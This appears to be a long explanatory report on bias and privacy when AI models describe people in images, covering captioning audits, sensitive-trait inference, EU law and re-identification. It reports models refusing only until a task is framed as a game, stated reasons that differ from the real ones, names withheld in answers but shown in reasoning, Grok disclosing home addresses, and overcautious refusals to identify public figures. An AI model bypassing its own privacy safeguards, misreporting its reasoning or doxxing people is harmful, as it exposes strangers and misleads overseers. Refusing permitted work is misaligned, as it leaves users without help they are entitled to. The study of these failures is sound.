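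By this measure, Hirota and colleagues found that Equalizer amplified gender bias in the caption as a whole, even though it reduced the number of wrong gender words. One possible reason is that a caption that begins with "A woman" may continue with whatever usually followed those words in training. A developer who measured only gender errors would have concluded that Equalizer had solved the problem.

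### Five harms that need different measures

Measures can disagree because "bias" covers several different harms. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes five, taken from an earlier version of *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The examples in the table come from the platform picture.

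| Harm | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | Giving someone an identity without their consent | Calling person B a man |
| Reifying | Treating a social group as a natural fact that anyone can see | Presenting a beard as proof that B is a man |
| Stereotyping | Applying an oversimplified belief about a group | Assuming from the wheelchair that person A is a patient and not a doctor |
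| Erasing | Failing to recognise a group's members or things tied to its identity | Reporting a wheelchair but not the person in it |
| Demeaning | Casting a group as less worthy of respect | Calling C's headscarf a costume |

Reducing one harm can increase another. Removing the words "man" and "woman" prevents a system from assigning genders, but it can also erase people's identities, as "four people at a counter" does in the civil rights photograph. In an example from Katzman and colleagues, a tagging system describes a picture of women marching for the vote as "people", "walking" and "street".

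The measures conflict in the same way. A system that agreed with human gender labels every time would get a perfect score on a test of accuracy. Katzman and colleagues would treat that score as a sign of reifying, because nobody can determine everyone's gender from a picture. A system can't do well on both tests, so the developer has to decide which harm matters more in a given product. Katzman and colleagues suggest that developers of a tool for blind users might reasonably consider erasing groups worse than sometimes applying a wrong tag, whereas a social network might remove tags to avoid demeaning people.

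Lists of forbidden words have a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues note that some words are harmful only in certain contexts or from certain speakers, so a ban also removes acceptable uses. Deleting a banned word with software can also make a sentence ungrammatical, which is more likely with nouns than with adjectives.

Wang and colleagues tested their measures on VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time, using 17,360 COCO images and 14,560 others whose captions came from the web. They flagged 65% of the COCO captions for including at least one word that the picture might not support. They call this figure an upper bound, and it is a very loose one. For example, their software treated "street" as a more specific kind of "road", so a harmless choice of word could count as an unsupported detail.

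Their study of ties found a subtler bias. VinVL was less likely to mention a tie when the main person in the picture was a woman, even after they allowed for the size and position of the objects. A caption that leaves out the tie can still be accurate, so someone would notice the bias only by comparing captions of women with captions of men. How often the system mentioned an object differed by gender for 23 kinds of object and by skin tone for 20. These totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers considered up to 500 kinds of object, and 500 tests at a 5% error rate would produce about 25 false positives by chance.

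VinVL's captions demeaned people less often than human captions did. None of its COCO captions contained a word from the researchers' lists of demeaning words, while 58 of the human captions did. Words that demean particular groups, most often "girl" for a woman, appeared in 27 of VinVL's captions and 178 of the human ones. The researchers think this is because VinVL used a narrower range of words than people do. Blandness therefore has some value, although it also produces captions like "A person playing tennis" that could fit thousands of pictures.

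### What is known about newer models

The figures for gender errors, marking and word choice all come from descriptions written by people or by systems that produced a single sentence. Today's assistants write paragraphs, answer questions and follow instructions, so the older results are more useful for deciding which biases to look for than for estimating how much bias remains.

More recent audits use generated images to isolate the effect of a person's race or gender. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision–Language Models* (2024) asked four models about images of Black and white men and women, keeping the rest of each scene the same. *VISTA* (2026) covers 19 topics, five of which are groups of people: Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and white. Each group has ten images that vary in gender, age and setting. If a model responds the same way to all ten, the group is probably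 the cause.

An image generator draws a "Hispanic" person using the look it has learned to associate with that label, so the audit may measure how a model responds to that look rather than to real people. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses generated images and leaves tests on real ones to future work. Ten pictures per group is also a small sample. If a model mentioned race in three of ten pictures of one group and in none of another, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

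Some evidence suggests that newer models also prefer male words. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) states its conclusion in its title, and that conclusion resembles what Hendricks and colleagues found in 2018. Suppressing female representations doesn't necessarily lead a model to describe a woman as a man, so this doesn't show that the 34% error rate has persisted.

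The data that models learn from is still unbalanced. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found that men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern were disproportionately linked with crime-related and negative content. They could also predict 60–70% of the gender bias in two models, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, from how often words and groups appeared together in the data. CLIP matches images with text and Stable Diffusion generates images, so neither is an assistant that describes people, but the result suggests that better data would remove much of the bias and leave a substantial part of it.

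Findings from an audit of one assistant may not hold for another. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL the same images and prompt, then trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each caption. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Claude often commented on lighting and used the words "black" and "white", while Gemini commented on camera angle. Models that differ so consistently in style may well also differ in how they describe different groups of people, although these stylistic habits are not themselves biases against anyone.

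All of these studies predate Claude Fable 5.2. They don't establish marking rates or gender errors for the newest models from any developer, or show how much a different prompt would change the results. A developer that claims its current assistant describes everyone equally would need to test that assistant with its actual instructions.

### Whether forbidding labels helps

Forbidding identity labels reliably prevents wrong labels, and it stops an assistant from mentioning race for some people but not others. Its effect on the rest of the description is disputed.

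Zhao and colleagues' captioning systems are a rough test of whether bias survives without racial labels, because five of the six never used a racial term. The classifier could still guess skin tone from their captions better than chance, but the differences were slight. When the researchers gave a classifier a numerical summary of each caption's meaning instead of its individual words, it scored between 52% and 56% on the systems' captions, close to guessing. The results show that some bias can survive without labels, but not that removing labels pushes bias into other words.

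The Equalizer result comes closer to showing such a shift, since gender errors fell while bias in the rest of the caption grew. But Equalizer encouraged the system to use the right gender word when the person was visible, so banning gender words completely might have had a different effect.

Katzman and colleagues cite research showing that some tagging systems tend to describe men by their professions and women by their appearance. Even when each word is accurate, the pattern suggests that work matters more for men and looks matter more for women. Banning "man" and "woman" would not prevent this, because a system could still apply words like "executive" and "beautiful" unevenly. According to *Perception of Visual Content* (2024), Sarhan and Hegelich found in 2023 that the generic descriptions AI tends to produce can also erase or stereotype social groups.

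The masked-word test poses a different problem for supporters of describing visible features, because it would penalise accurate descriptions. If an assistant mentions beards and skirts, a classifier will often guess gender correctly, just as a listener would. The assistant could pass only by leaving out everything that differs on average between men and women, including much of what helps a traveller recognise someone. A fairer test would compare descriptions of men and women with the same visible features, for example by measuring whether the assistant mentions a woman's tie as often as a man's.

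To test a ban directly, researchers would run one model on the same matched pictures with and without the ban, then count the guessed jobs, opinions and details given for each person. The experiments by Hendricks, Zhao, Hirota and their colleagues were not designed to do this. Until someone runs this test on a particular assistant, its developer can claim that a ban prevents wrong labels, but not that it produces equal treatment.

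These studies also affect the case for the other positions. Unequal errors are the biggest problem for an assistant that passes on a sighted person's first impressions, since the 2018 system misgendered women about eight times as often as men. An assistant that puts bystanders first says less about each person, which leaves less room for unequal treatment. The tagging experiment supports that restraint, because people mostly made judgements about strangers after mentioning plainer facts.

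## Can sensitive traits be read from a picture?

An assistant that treats every group alike could still guess each stranger's religion, health and sexual orientation. OpenAI trained its model to refuse such ungrounded inferences, but a developer still has to decide which conclusions a picture supports. Most of the difficult cases fall between things anyone can see, such as a wheelchair, and things no one can see, such as a person's immigration status.

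### Sorting traits by what the picture shows

| Kind of trait | Examples | What a description may state | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly visible | A wheelchair, a white cane, a missing arm | The thing itself, in plain words | The diagnosis behind it |
| Conventionally signalled | A headscarf, a pride badge | The garment or badge, and any wording on it | The wearer's religion or sexual orientation |
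| Statistically guessable | Age, gender | A broad age band, and features such as a beard or a skirt | An exact age, or a gender stated as fact |
| Not visible | Sexual orientation, immigration status, most diagnoses, character | Nothing about the trait | Any guess, even a hedged one |

Conventional signals of sensitive traits are less reliable than they seem. A gay person may wear a rainbow badge, but so may a gay person's friend or a nurse whose hospital handed out badges. Many Muslim women and girls wear headscarves, but so do some Jewish and Christian women and some people who have lost their hair during chemotherapy. The description "wearing a headscarf" is accurate for all of these wearers.

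Some people wear signals that they want strangers to understand. In Britain, a green lanyard printed with sunflowers is a sign to staff that the wearer may have a disability that isn't visible. Leaving the lanyard out of a description would defeat the wearer's purpose, so the assistant can describe it and, if the user asks, explain what it usually means.

A trait can count as "not visible" even if it can be guessed from a picture better than chance, as software has done even with sexual orientation. It matters more how often a guess about a particular stranger would be right, and how much it would harm the stranger if someone said it aloud.

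### Gender and age

Early gender classifiers were accurate on average but much less accurate for some groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems on a new set of faces balanced by gender and skin type. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Older test collections could easily miss such a gap. In one that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. A system that was wrong about 1% of lighter-skinned people and 30% of darker-skinned people would still score about 95% on that collection.

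*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) used 2,450 Instagram pictures, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags. On average, four commercial services correctly classified the gender of 98.3% of women, 97.6% of men, 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. Amazon's service was right about only 61.7% of trans men. The researchers recorded 0% accuracy for non-binary people without running a test, because no correct answer was possible.

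Confidence scores were not a reliable way to spot the errors. One service misclassified a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket at a confidence of 0.951, above Facebook's usual 80% threshold. Three of the four services misgendered a trans woman who had written that someone in a shop called her "sir" after she had spent an hour getting ready.

SciTechDaily reports that researchers want companies to replace gender labels with more specific ones such as "long hair". *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that efforts to fix gender classifiers pay too little attention to the people being classified, who are the authority on their own gender.

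These error rates are now history, but it remains relevant that the errors fell mostly on people whom strangers already misdescribe.

For age, the broad bands in the museums' rules are usually enough.

### Feelings

Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for anyone to read the emotion from the face alone. According to Barrett's summary of the data, people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache.

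The review identifies three problems that a better camera would not solve. Facial expressions are unreliable signs of emotion because people often express the same emotion in different ways. They are also not specific, since the same expression accompanies different emotions. Findings from one culture or situation may not hold in another.

An assistant can use the surroundings as well as the face. Tears at a graveside are better evidence of grief than tears on a windy platform. But the surroundings can also mislead, and they are better evidence about the occasion than about the person. "The person's eyes are wet" describes what the picture shows, whatever the cause.

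"Smiling" is acceptable for the same reason, as long as the assistant uses it to describe the shape of the mouth and doesn't infer that the person is happy.

### A classifier for sexual orientation

The best-known claim that software can read an invisible trait comes from *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, a study by the psychologists Kosinski and Wang. They used more than 35,000 pictures of people who had described themselves as gay or straight on a dating website. A face-recognition program converted each face into numbers, and a classifier learned which numbers went with which orientation. Given pairs of people, one gay and one straight, the classifier picked out the gay person in 91% of the pairs of men and 83% of the pairs of women, while human judges did little better than chance.

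The result for men depended on having five pictures of each man, whereas a stranger usually appears in one. Everyone in the study was white, and the researchers left out bisexual people. Still, the classifier did about as well on Facebook profile pictures, and two other teams have replicated the result with their own data, one of them in *A Replication Study* (2019).

The dispute is mainly about what the classifier detected. Kosinski and Wang emphasised the shape of the face and suggested that the pattern fits a theory about hormones before birth. Critics replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that some differences were superficial. In the composite pictures, for example, the average straight woman appears to wear eyeshadow. Kosinski and Wang's own account partly supports the critics, because it also mentions eye make-up, necklines and baseball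 caps.

If grooming explains most of the result, the classifier has learned how gay and straight Americans presented themselves online at one time, and it may fail elsewhere. That would weaken the claim about biology but would not remove the threat to privacy, because people are just as exposed whether software infers their sexual orientation from a haircut or a jawline.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) cites a 2020 study, since retracted, that claimed to detect a criminal tendency from faces. It compares such work with the theories of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who thought he could recognise criminals by their features.

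### Why a good detector is often wrong

A detector can look accurate in a test and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of people have some trait and that a detector has 90% *sensitivity* and 90% *specificity*, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have the trait and clears 90% of those who don't.

Of 1,000 strangers, 50 have the trait, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who don't have it. The probability that a flagged person has the trait is therefore

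45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32,

or 32%. The detector is wrong about two of every three people it flags, because there are so many more people without the trait to be wrong about.

The result depends heavily on how common the trait is:

| Share of people with the trait | Share of flagged people who have it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

One reason to treat gender differently from a diagnosis is that the same detector would usually be right when it flagged a trait that half the population shares, but nearly always wrong when it flagged a rare illness.

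Overall accuracy hides the problem. The detector in the example classifies 90% of the 1,000 people correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 95% correctly.

Some of these guesses can still be informative despite low base rates. Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Among the 100 men their classifier would score highest, 47 would be gay, and among the top ten, nine would be. Selecting only the top ten would miss 61 of the 70 gay men, but most of the guesses would be correct, which is enough for someone who wants to find a few gay men to harass.

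So the chance of error is a strong argument against guessing about whichever stranger the user asks about, but a weak one against a system that searches a crowd for the easiest cases, because the main danger there is that its guesses will be correct.

### When the guess is right

A correct guess about a sensitive trait, such as sexual orientation, can do more damage than a mistaken one. Datta and colleagues note that 66 countries criminalise same-sex sexual activity and that six UN member states can punish it by death. Even where the law protects gay people, a correct guess could reveal something a person has not told their family or employer.

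Greater accuracy makes this harm worse. If the detector in the example improved to 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would wrongly flag about ten people instead of 95, but it would correctly expose about 50 instead of 45. A developer who objected only to errors would have to welcome this change.

Kosinski and Wang conclude that privacy protections will eventually fail, and that the safety of gay people depends on tolerance and human rights. They may be right about governments and criminals, who can build their own tools. But that doesn't mean an assistant used by millions should guess a stranger's sexual orientation from a photo for anyone with a phone.

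Sensitive traits can be read from pictures that don't show the person. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected images from Reddit, mostly of rooms and objects. They labelled what they could work out about the person who posted each image, then dropped any label that the person's recent comments contradicted. This left 554 labels, less than a tenth of them from images that showed any part of a person.

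The best of seven models, GPT-4V, inferred 77.6% of the labels correctly. Its results varied by trait:

| Trait | Correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 94.5% |
| Place of residence | 87.0% |
| Education | 77.8% |
| Occupation | 77.4% |
| Age | 74.4% |
| Marital status | 69.2% |
| Income | 46.3% |

These figures don't apply to an arbitrary photograph, because the researchers kept only traits that a person could infer. They also left out race and mental health for ethical reasons. The study is better evidence that models can replace a human investigator when the clues are present. Human labelling took about 40 hours and cost about $1,400, while GPT-4V did the same work in five minutes for $12.

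GPT-4V's refusals gave little protection. It declined 54.5% of plainly worded questions, but none after the researchers presented the task as a game and added guidance on how to reason.

In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and asked seven models and 60 human volunteers to infer traits of whoever had made each one. The researchers call the models' abilities superhuman. Using frames from the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.3% of its answers about occupation right, against 29.9% for the volunteers.

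But Gemini answered "unknown" for 56.8% of the videos, and the volunteers always gave an answer. The share of videos for which Gemini named the right occupation was

(1 − 0.568) × 0.683 ≈ 0.295,

or 29.5%, almost the same as the human figure. Gemini was better at knowing when to guess, which is a real advantage, but it did not work out more people's jobs.

Some of the reasoning relied on stereotypes. One model inferred that a video's maker was a woman partly because the camera moved slowly over stone railings and reflections in water, and that she was single because nobody else appeared. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the objects that models had cited as evidence and asked again. For some traits, the objects a model mentioned most had little influence on its answer. Asking an assistant "What makes you think so?" therefore helps people judge the stated reason, but the real reason may be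 different.

Both studies concern the people who made or posted the pictures. A single photograph of a railway platform offers fewer clues about person B, who is just passing through. The risk grows when someone has many pictures of the same person. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) studies how a system can combine details from several photographs to infer traits such as a health condition. A live camera that follows a stranger for ten minutes would supply many pictures of that person.

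### Stereotypes behind a refusal

Newer models generally refuse to guess someone's sexual orientation when a user asks directly. Datta and colleagues showed image models from Google and OpenAI 150 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was gay or straight, and both models consistently declined. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, Google's model refused 92% of the time and OpenAI's 91%, so both answered some comparisons without being tricked into it.

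The same models complied far more often with requests to edit a face to look gay or straight. Google's refused at most 0.1% of these requests and OpenAI's between 17% and 30%, depending on the collection of faces. In a small pilot, the models often added a partner or a rainbow flag, so the researchers told them not to add people or symbols. A separate classifier could still tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

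The researchers then gave the edited pictures back to the models without explaining the edits, and asked for a short sketch of each person as a character in a novel. Jobs in fashion and theatre were more common in sketches of the "gay" versions, and football was more common in those of the "straight" versions.

The experiment used generated faces that the models had made stereotypical, so it doesn't measure how they describe real strangers. But it shows that refusing the direct question doesn't remove the association. A user who asks for a "vivid" description of person B may get a profession and a personality that the model would refuse to guess if asked directly. Developers should test open-ended prompts as well as questions the model should refuse.

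### What models add when they hear about a disability

A similar problem arises when the user mentions a disability. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* tested 15 models on 200 computer-generated pictures of people at work and in everyday activities. The researchers used three prompts:

- The neutral prompt was "Describe the person in the image."
- The disability prompt added that the person "may have" one of nine kinds of disability, such as a hearing impairment or a mental health disorder.
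- The mitigation prompt kept the mention of disability but asked for a description that was "factual and neutral, avoiding assumptions, stereotypes or character judgments".

The picture stayed the same, so any new claim about the person came from the wording of the prompt. In the paper's example, the neutral description is of someone working at a computer in a calm, tidy office. When the prompt mentions mental health, the same person is described as seeming withdrawn and tense, and the lighting as possibly reflecting emotional strain.

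Another language model compared each pair of descriptions and judged whether the one written after the disability prompt added unsupported interpretation. The table shows how often the judging model found such additions, before and after mitigation.

| Model | Disability prompt | Mitigation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 31.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.3% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 1.3% |
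| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 36.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o's low rate is less impressive because it wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 41.7% of cases. The mitigation prompt barely changed how often it declined. A blind user who mentioned a friend's depression might therefore get no description.

Of the disabilities mentioned in prompts, autism and attention disorders led models to speculate most, in 72.6% of cases on average. Open stereotypes, such as calling someone brave for doing an ordinary job, were much rarer and almost disappeared after mitigation. Models also speculated more about white people than Black people, and more about men than women.

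The improvement is encouraging because it took only one extra sentence. But that sentence closely matched what the judge was checking, so a large drop is unsurprising. The mitigation improved the tone less. Software that scores how respectfully a text treats someone still rated Claude Haiku 4.5's description lower than the neutral one in 84% of pairs, down from 91%.

The judge compared the texts without access to the pictures. The researchers checked it against two people, who labelled 120 descriptions and at first disagreed about 15 of them. The researchers also mentioned disability only in words, never by showing an aid, so their audit doesn't show whether person A's wheelchair would prompt the same speculation. That would be easy to test with the same three prompts.

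If a user says that Person A has multiple sclerosis, the assistant can accept this and describe the picture as it otherwise would have. The diagnosis shouldn't lead it to describe A's posture as tired.

### What European law forbids

Two EU laws are relevant to these inferences. The AI Act regulates what certain systems may do, and the GDPR regulates the use of information about people.

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender, age and health are not on the list. Unlike the GDPR, the act counts data as biometric even if it does not allow anyone to identify the person, so a system could break the ban without creating a face template for matching.

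An ordinary description probably falls outside the ban. The act defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to assign people to categories based on their bodies or behaviour. A general assistant that describes the people nearby has a different purpose. A headscarf is clothing, not a bodily characteristic, and "dark brown skin" describes a colour without inferring a race. An assistant that answered "Which of these people is Jewish?" by examining faces would come much closer to what the act forbids. The ban has no exception for accessibility, so a developer could not defend such an answer on the grounds that the user was blind.

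The act's rule on emotions is narrower, banning systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The act's preamble gives reasons that closely match the conclusions of Barrett and colleagues, including limited reliability and a lack of specificity. It also distinguishes emotions from readily apparent expressions, so detecting a smile or a frown doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer how someone feels. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions.

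A system can therefore safely say "B's eyes are wet", whereas "B is sad" is an inference about emotion. The ban on such inferences covers only work and education, so it doesn't apply when a traveller asks about a fellow passenger. It is less clear whether it applies when a blind teacher asks which pupils look upset. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat improving accessibility for blind or deaf employees and students as a possible medical reason for an exemption, but they are not binding and don't say that every description of a pupil's mood would qualify.

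Outside work and education, systems intended to recognise emotions count as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone those duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must also tell the people exposed to it, but this duty does not apply to a private person such as the traveller.

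The GDPR may affect ordinary descriptions more often. Its stricter protection covers information that reveals an identifiable person's ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, even indirectly. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice mean that a company can't avoid this rule by saying its assistant was only guessing. In July 2023, in a case involving Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In October 2024, it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer.

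These rulings, read broadly, could cover any mention of a wheelchair. But under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices, footage of someone using a wheelchair or wearing glasses is not automatically sensitive data. It becomes sensitive when somebody processes it to deduce a sensitive trait. The guidelines are older than all these rulings, so the court might not agree with them. They still give developers a legal reason to prefer "uses a powered wheelchair" to any guess about why.

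The GDPR has no exception written for accessibility either. A company can process sensitive data with the person's explicit consent, which a bystander hasn't given, or when the person has clearly made the information public. The Board warns that walking into a camera's view does not count as making it public. The company's safest course in Europe is to describe what the camera shows, draw no conclusion about a protected trait, and delete the picture once it has answered.

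## Does leaving out the name keep a stranger from being found?

An assistant can leave out person A's name, draw no conclusion about A's health, and still say enough for someone to find A. If it mentions a powered wheelchair and a hospital lanyard, a listener knows roughly where A works and whom to look for there. These details help the traveller little, because A is only a few steps away. They are more useful to someone who hears the description later, or sees the picture online, and wants to find A another day.

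### Clues besides the face

Readable text reveals the most because nobody has to infer anything from it. *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor* (2017) catalogued private information in photographs, including names on badges and clothing. The crest on C's uniform is a weaker clue because it only narrows the search to the children at one school.

Other clues depend on what else the searcher can find. A distinctive tattoo may appear in another picture that carries a name. Somebody who recognises one person in a group can look for the others among that person's friends. A sign at an event gives a place and often a date, and organisers tend to publish the names of speakers.

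Ordinary clothes can be enough to follow someone through a day. The Marshall Project (2025) describes Track, a tool from the company Veritone that finds a person by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. Most laws that limit how police identify people don't cover Track because it doesn't use biometric data. Biometric Update reports that American police forces and universities use it, and that Veritone advertises it as working without personally identifiable information, even though its purpose is to follow individuals. Museums tell their describers to mention many of the same features, so a good description of a stranger is close to a search request for such a tool.

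*Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis et al., 2026) rates a name or workplace ID as sensitive alone and severe when combined with other details. It rates appearance and location as moderate risks that grow in combination.

### How few details it takes

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly combinations narrow a search. Person A lives in a town of 100,000 people. One in 200 of them uses a powered wheelchair, one in 50 works at the hospital and one in 10 has short grey hair. If these traits are independent, meaning that having one makes the others no more or less likely, the expected number of people with all three is

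100,000 × 1/200 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1.

| What the listener learns | Residents who fit, on average |
|---|---|
| Uses a powered wheelchair | 500 |
| Also has short grey hair | 50 |
| Also works at the hospital | 1 |

"One" is an average, so A may not be the only match. A certainly fits, and each of the other 99,999 residents has a 1 in 100,000 chance of fitting too. The probability that none of them does is

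(1 − 1/100,000)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37.

A fourth trait that one person in ten shares would raise this to about 90%. A's dark brown skin might be such a trait in some towns.

Real traits are rarely independent, and correlation can move the count either way. The correct calculation multiplies the number of wheelchair users by the share of them who work at the hospital, then by the share of that group with short grey hair. Suppose the hospital makes a point of hiring disabled staff, so that one in 25 wheelchair users works there, and a quarter of those have short grey hair. The expected number of matches is 500 × 1/25 × 1/4 = 5. Suppose instead that most wheelchair users in the town have retired, so that only one in 250 works at the hospital, and one in ten of those has short grey hair. The expected number is then 0.2, and A is very probably the only match. A developer can't know which case applies to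 a given stranger, so multiplying population averages is a poor way to show that a description is safe.

Privacy researchers call this kind of protection *k-anonymity*. A set of records is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it fits at least k people. In the table, k is roughly 500, then 50, then 1. A large k doesn't hide everything. All 500 people in the first row use a wheelchair, so anyone who knows that A is among them learns that A uses one.

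The traveller needs a description that fits exactly one person on the platform, but the same description can still have a large k in the town. "The person sitting nearest to you, on your left" singles out A on the platform and is useless to a searcher an hour later. A red coat would be nearly as good, since A may wear something else tomorrow, but A's employer will probably be the same next week. An assistant can therefore help the traveller and protect A by preferring details that soon go out of date.

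The best-known evidence that ordinary details can together identify a person comes from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), she used American census data to estimate that 87% of the population were probably unique by five-digit ZIP code, date of birth and gender. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders make 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations, far more than the number of people in a typical ZIP code, which helps explain the result. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, Sweeney used the same three facts and a voter list to identify the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

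Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%. Neither figure applies directly to photographs, because a photograph of someone doesn't show their date of birth. Sweeney's results for less precise locations are more useful here. Replacing the postcode with the town reduced the share of people who were unique to 53%, and replacing it with the county reduced it to 18%, according to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Being vague about one detail can therefore protect many people.

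### Joining details across pictures

One picture may show a face and a coat, and another may show the same coat beside a name. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can make such connections. They invented 40 people, made ten images and a written profile for each, and asked commercial and freely downloadable models questions that required linking facts about the same person. For some questions, the models had to judge whether two images showed the same person. Others required several steps, such as going from a face to a place to an identity.

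Qwen3-VL, a model anyone can download, answered 87% of these questions correctly and refused about 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered only 46% correctly, mainly because it refused 45% of them. When it did answer, it was right 91% of the time. GPT-5's protection therefore came from refusing, which it did more often in Chinese (56% of questions) than in English (43%).

The invented profiles made linking easier than it would be in real life, because the researchers had planted consistent clues. A system describing a stranger on a platform wouldn't have ten matching images of that person, although a camera that runs all day could collect them.

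Knowing a stranger's name makes it much cheaper to find out more about them. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches public sources and assembles a profile of a person. It typically starts from a full name and an affiliation, both of which A's lanyard supplies. More than 90% of the facts it gathered were accurate, and a profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3.

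### A refusal that covered only faces

Anthropic says Claude refuses to name people in images. In 2026, one user informally tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would also withhold a name it could work out from other clues. The test used one photograph each of five public figures.

Opus generally declined to recognise faces, but it inferred a name for three of the five people from context such as tattoos, an event or a companion's clothing, in some cases with the help of a web search. One name appeared in the answer. The other two appeared only in the summary of the model's reasoning, which the app displayed alongside a refusal. Opus inferred no name from the two photographs that offered little context.

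Five pictures are too few to estimate how often this happens. The tester also included no private individuals and did not show Opus the same person with and without the clues, so Opus may have recognised some famous faces and then cited the context as its reason. The result is still worrying for someone like person A, whose lanyard would be a better clue than anything in those photographs.

The tester proposed that an assistant should use its tools to identify someone only if the picture clearly comes from a public event or the media, or shows a public figure, and that it should stop if the request suggests surveillance or harassment. This rule would protect all three people on the platform. The exception for public events is too broad, because a conference photograph may show a private person in the audience as well as the speaker. The rule would work better if it depended on the person's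 role at the event.

Refusing every question about identity also makes a system less useful. *ToolSmith* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused to identify who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. Because of these refusals, it scored below much smaller models on some benchmarks. A blind reader of a news site might likewise not learn who is in the main photograph if the caption doesn't name them.

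### What happens when the assistant can search

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how well models with web search can identify anonymous people. They tested text, so the results apply more to descriptions than to pictures. They generated 822 interviews about work, each based on public information about a real person who had once answered questions on Reddit. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then told the models to identify the speaker, allowing up to ten searches per interview.

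The five best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. For six configurations, high-confidence answers were right 89% to 97% of the time, so a searcher could discard the doubtful answers and trust most of the rest. Three models could also name 15% to 28% of the people without searching.

These rates would be much lower for a description of a stranger. Each interview contained about 800 words of answers, and the subjects had linked to their own web pages. The description of A in the equality position's answer is about 15 words, and A may have no public presence.

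When Wen and Li instructed the models to respect privacy, correct naming fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it, and 58% of them still described what made the person distinctive. Because an instruction not to say a name leaves the search in place, developers need to stop the search itself and check what the assistant retrieves as well as what it says.

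Someone who learns a stranger's name may next ask for the stranger's address. For *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré entered the names of 33 private individuals into Grok, xAI's assistant. Grok returned correct current home addresses for ten of them, out-of-date addresses for seven and work addresses for four. In a dozen other cases it gave personal details that were not the named person's, which could send a stalker to the wrong home. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused comparable requests.

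In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI all declined to provide "someone's home address". But when Sherman asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to look, both explained. Gemini volunteered the names of companies that sell such information, while ChatGPT named them only after a further question. Sherman never named a target, so the assistants may have treated the questions as general curiosity. But Sherman also notes that abusers have used these companies for decades to find and attack people, mostly women, which is a good reason for an assistant not to make the search easier.

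### How precisely a model can place a photograph

The traveller knows which station this is, but someone who finds the picture online may not, and could use it to learn where A catches a train. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists tracking and threats to women among the risks of software that can work out where a photograph was taken.

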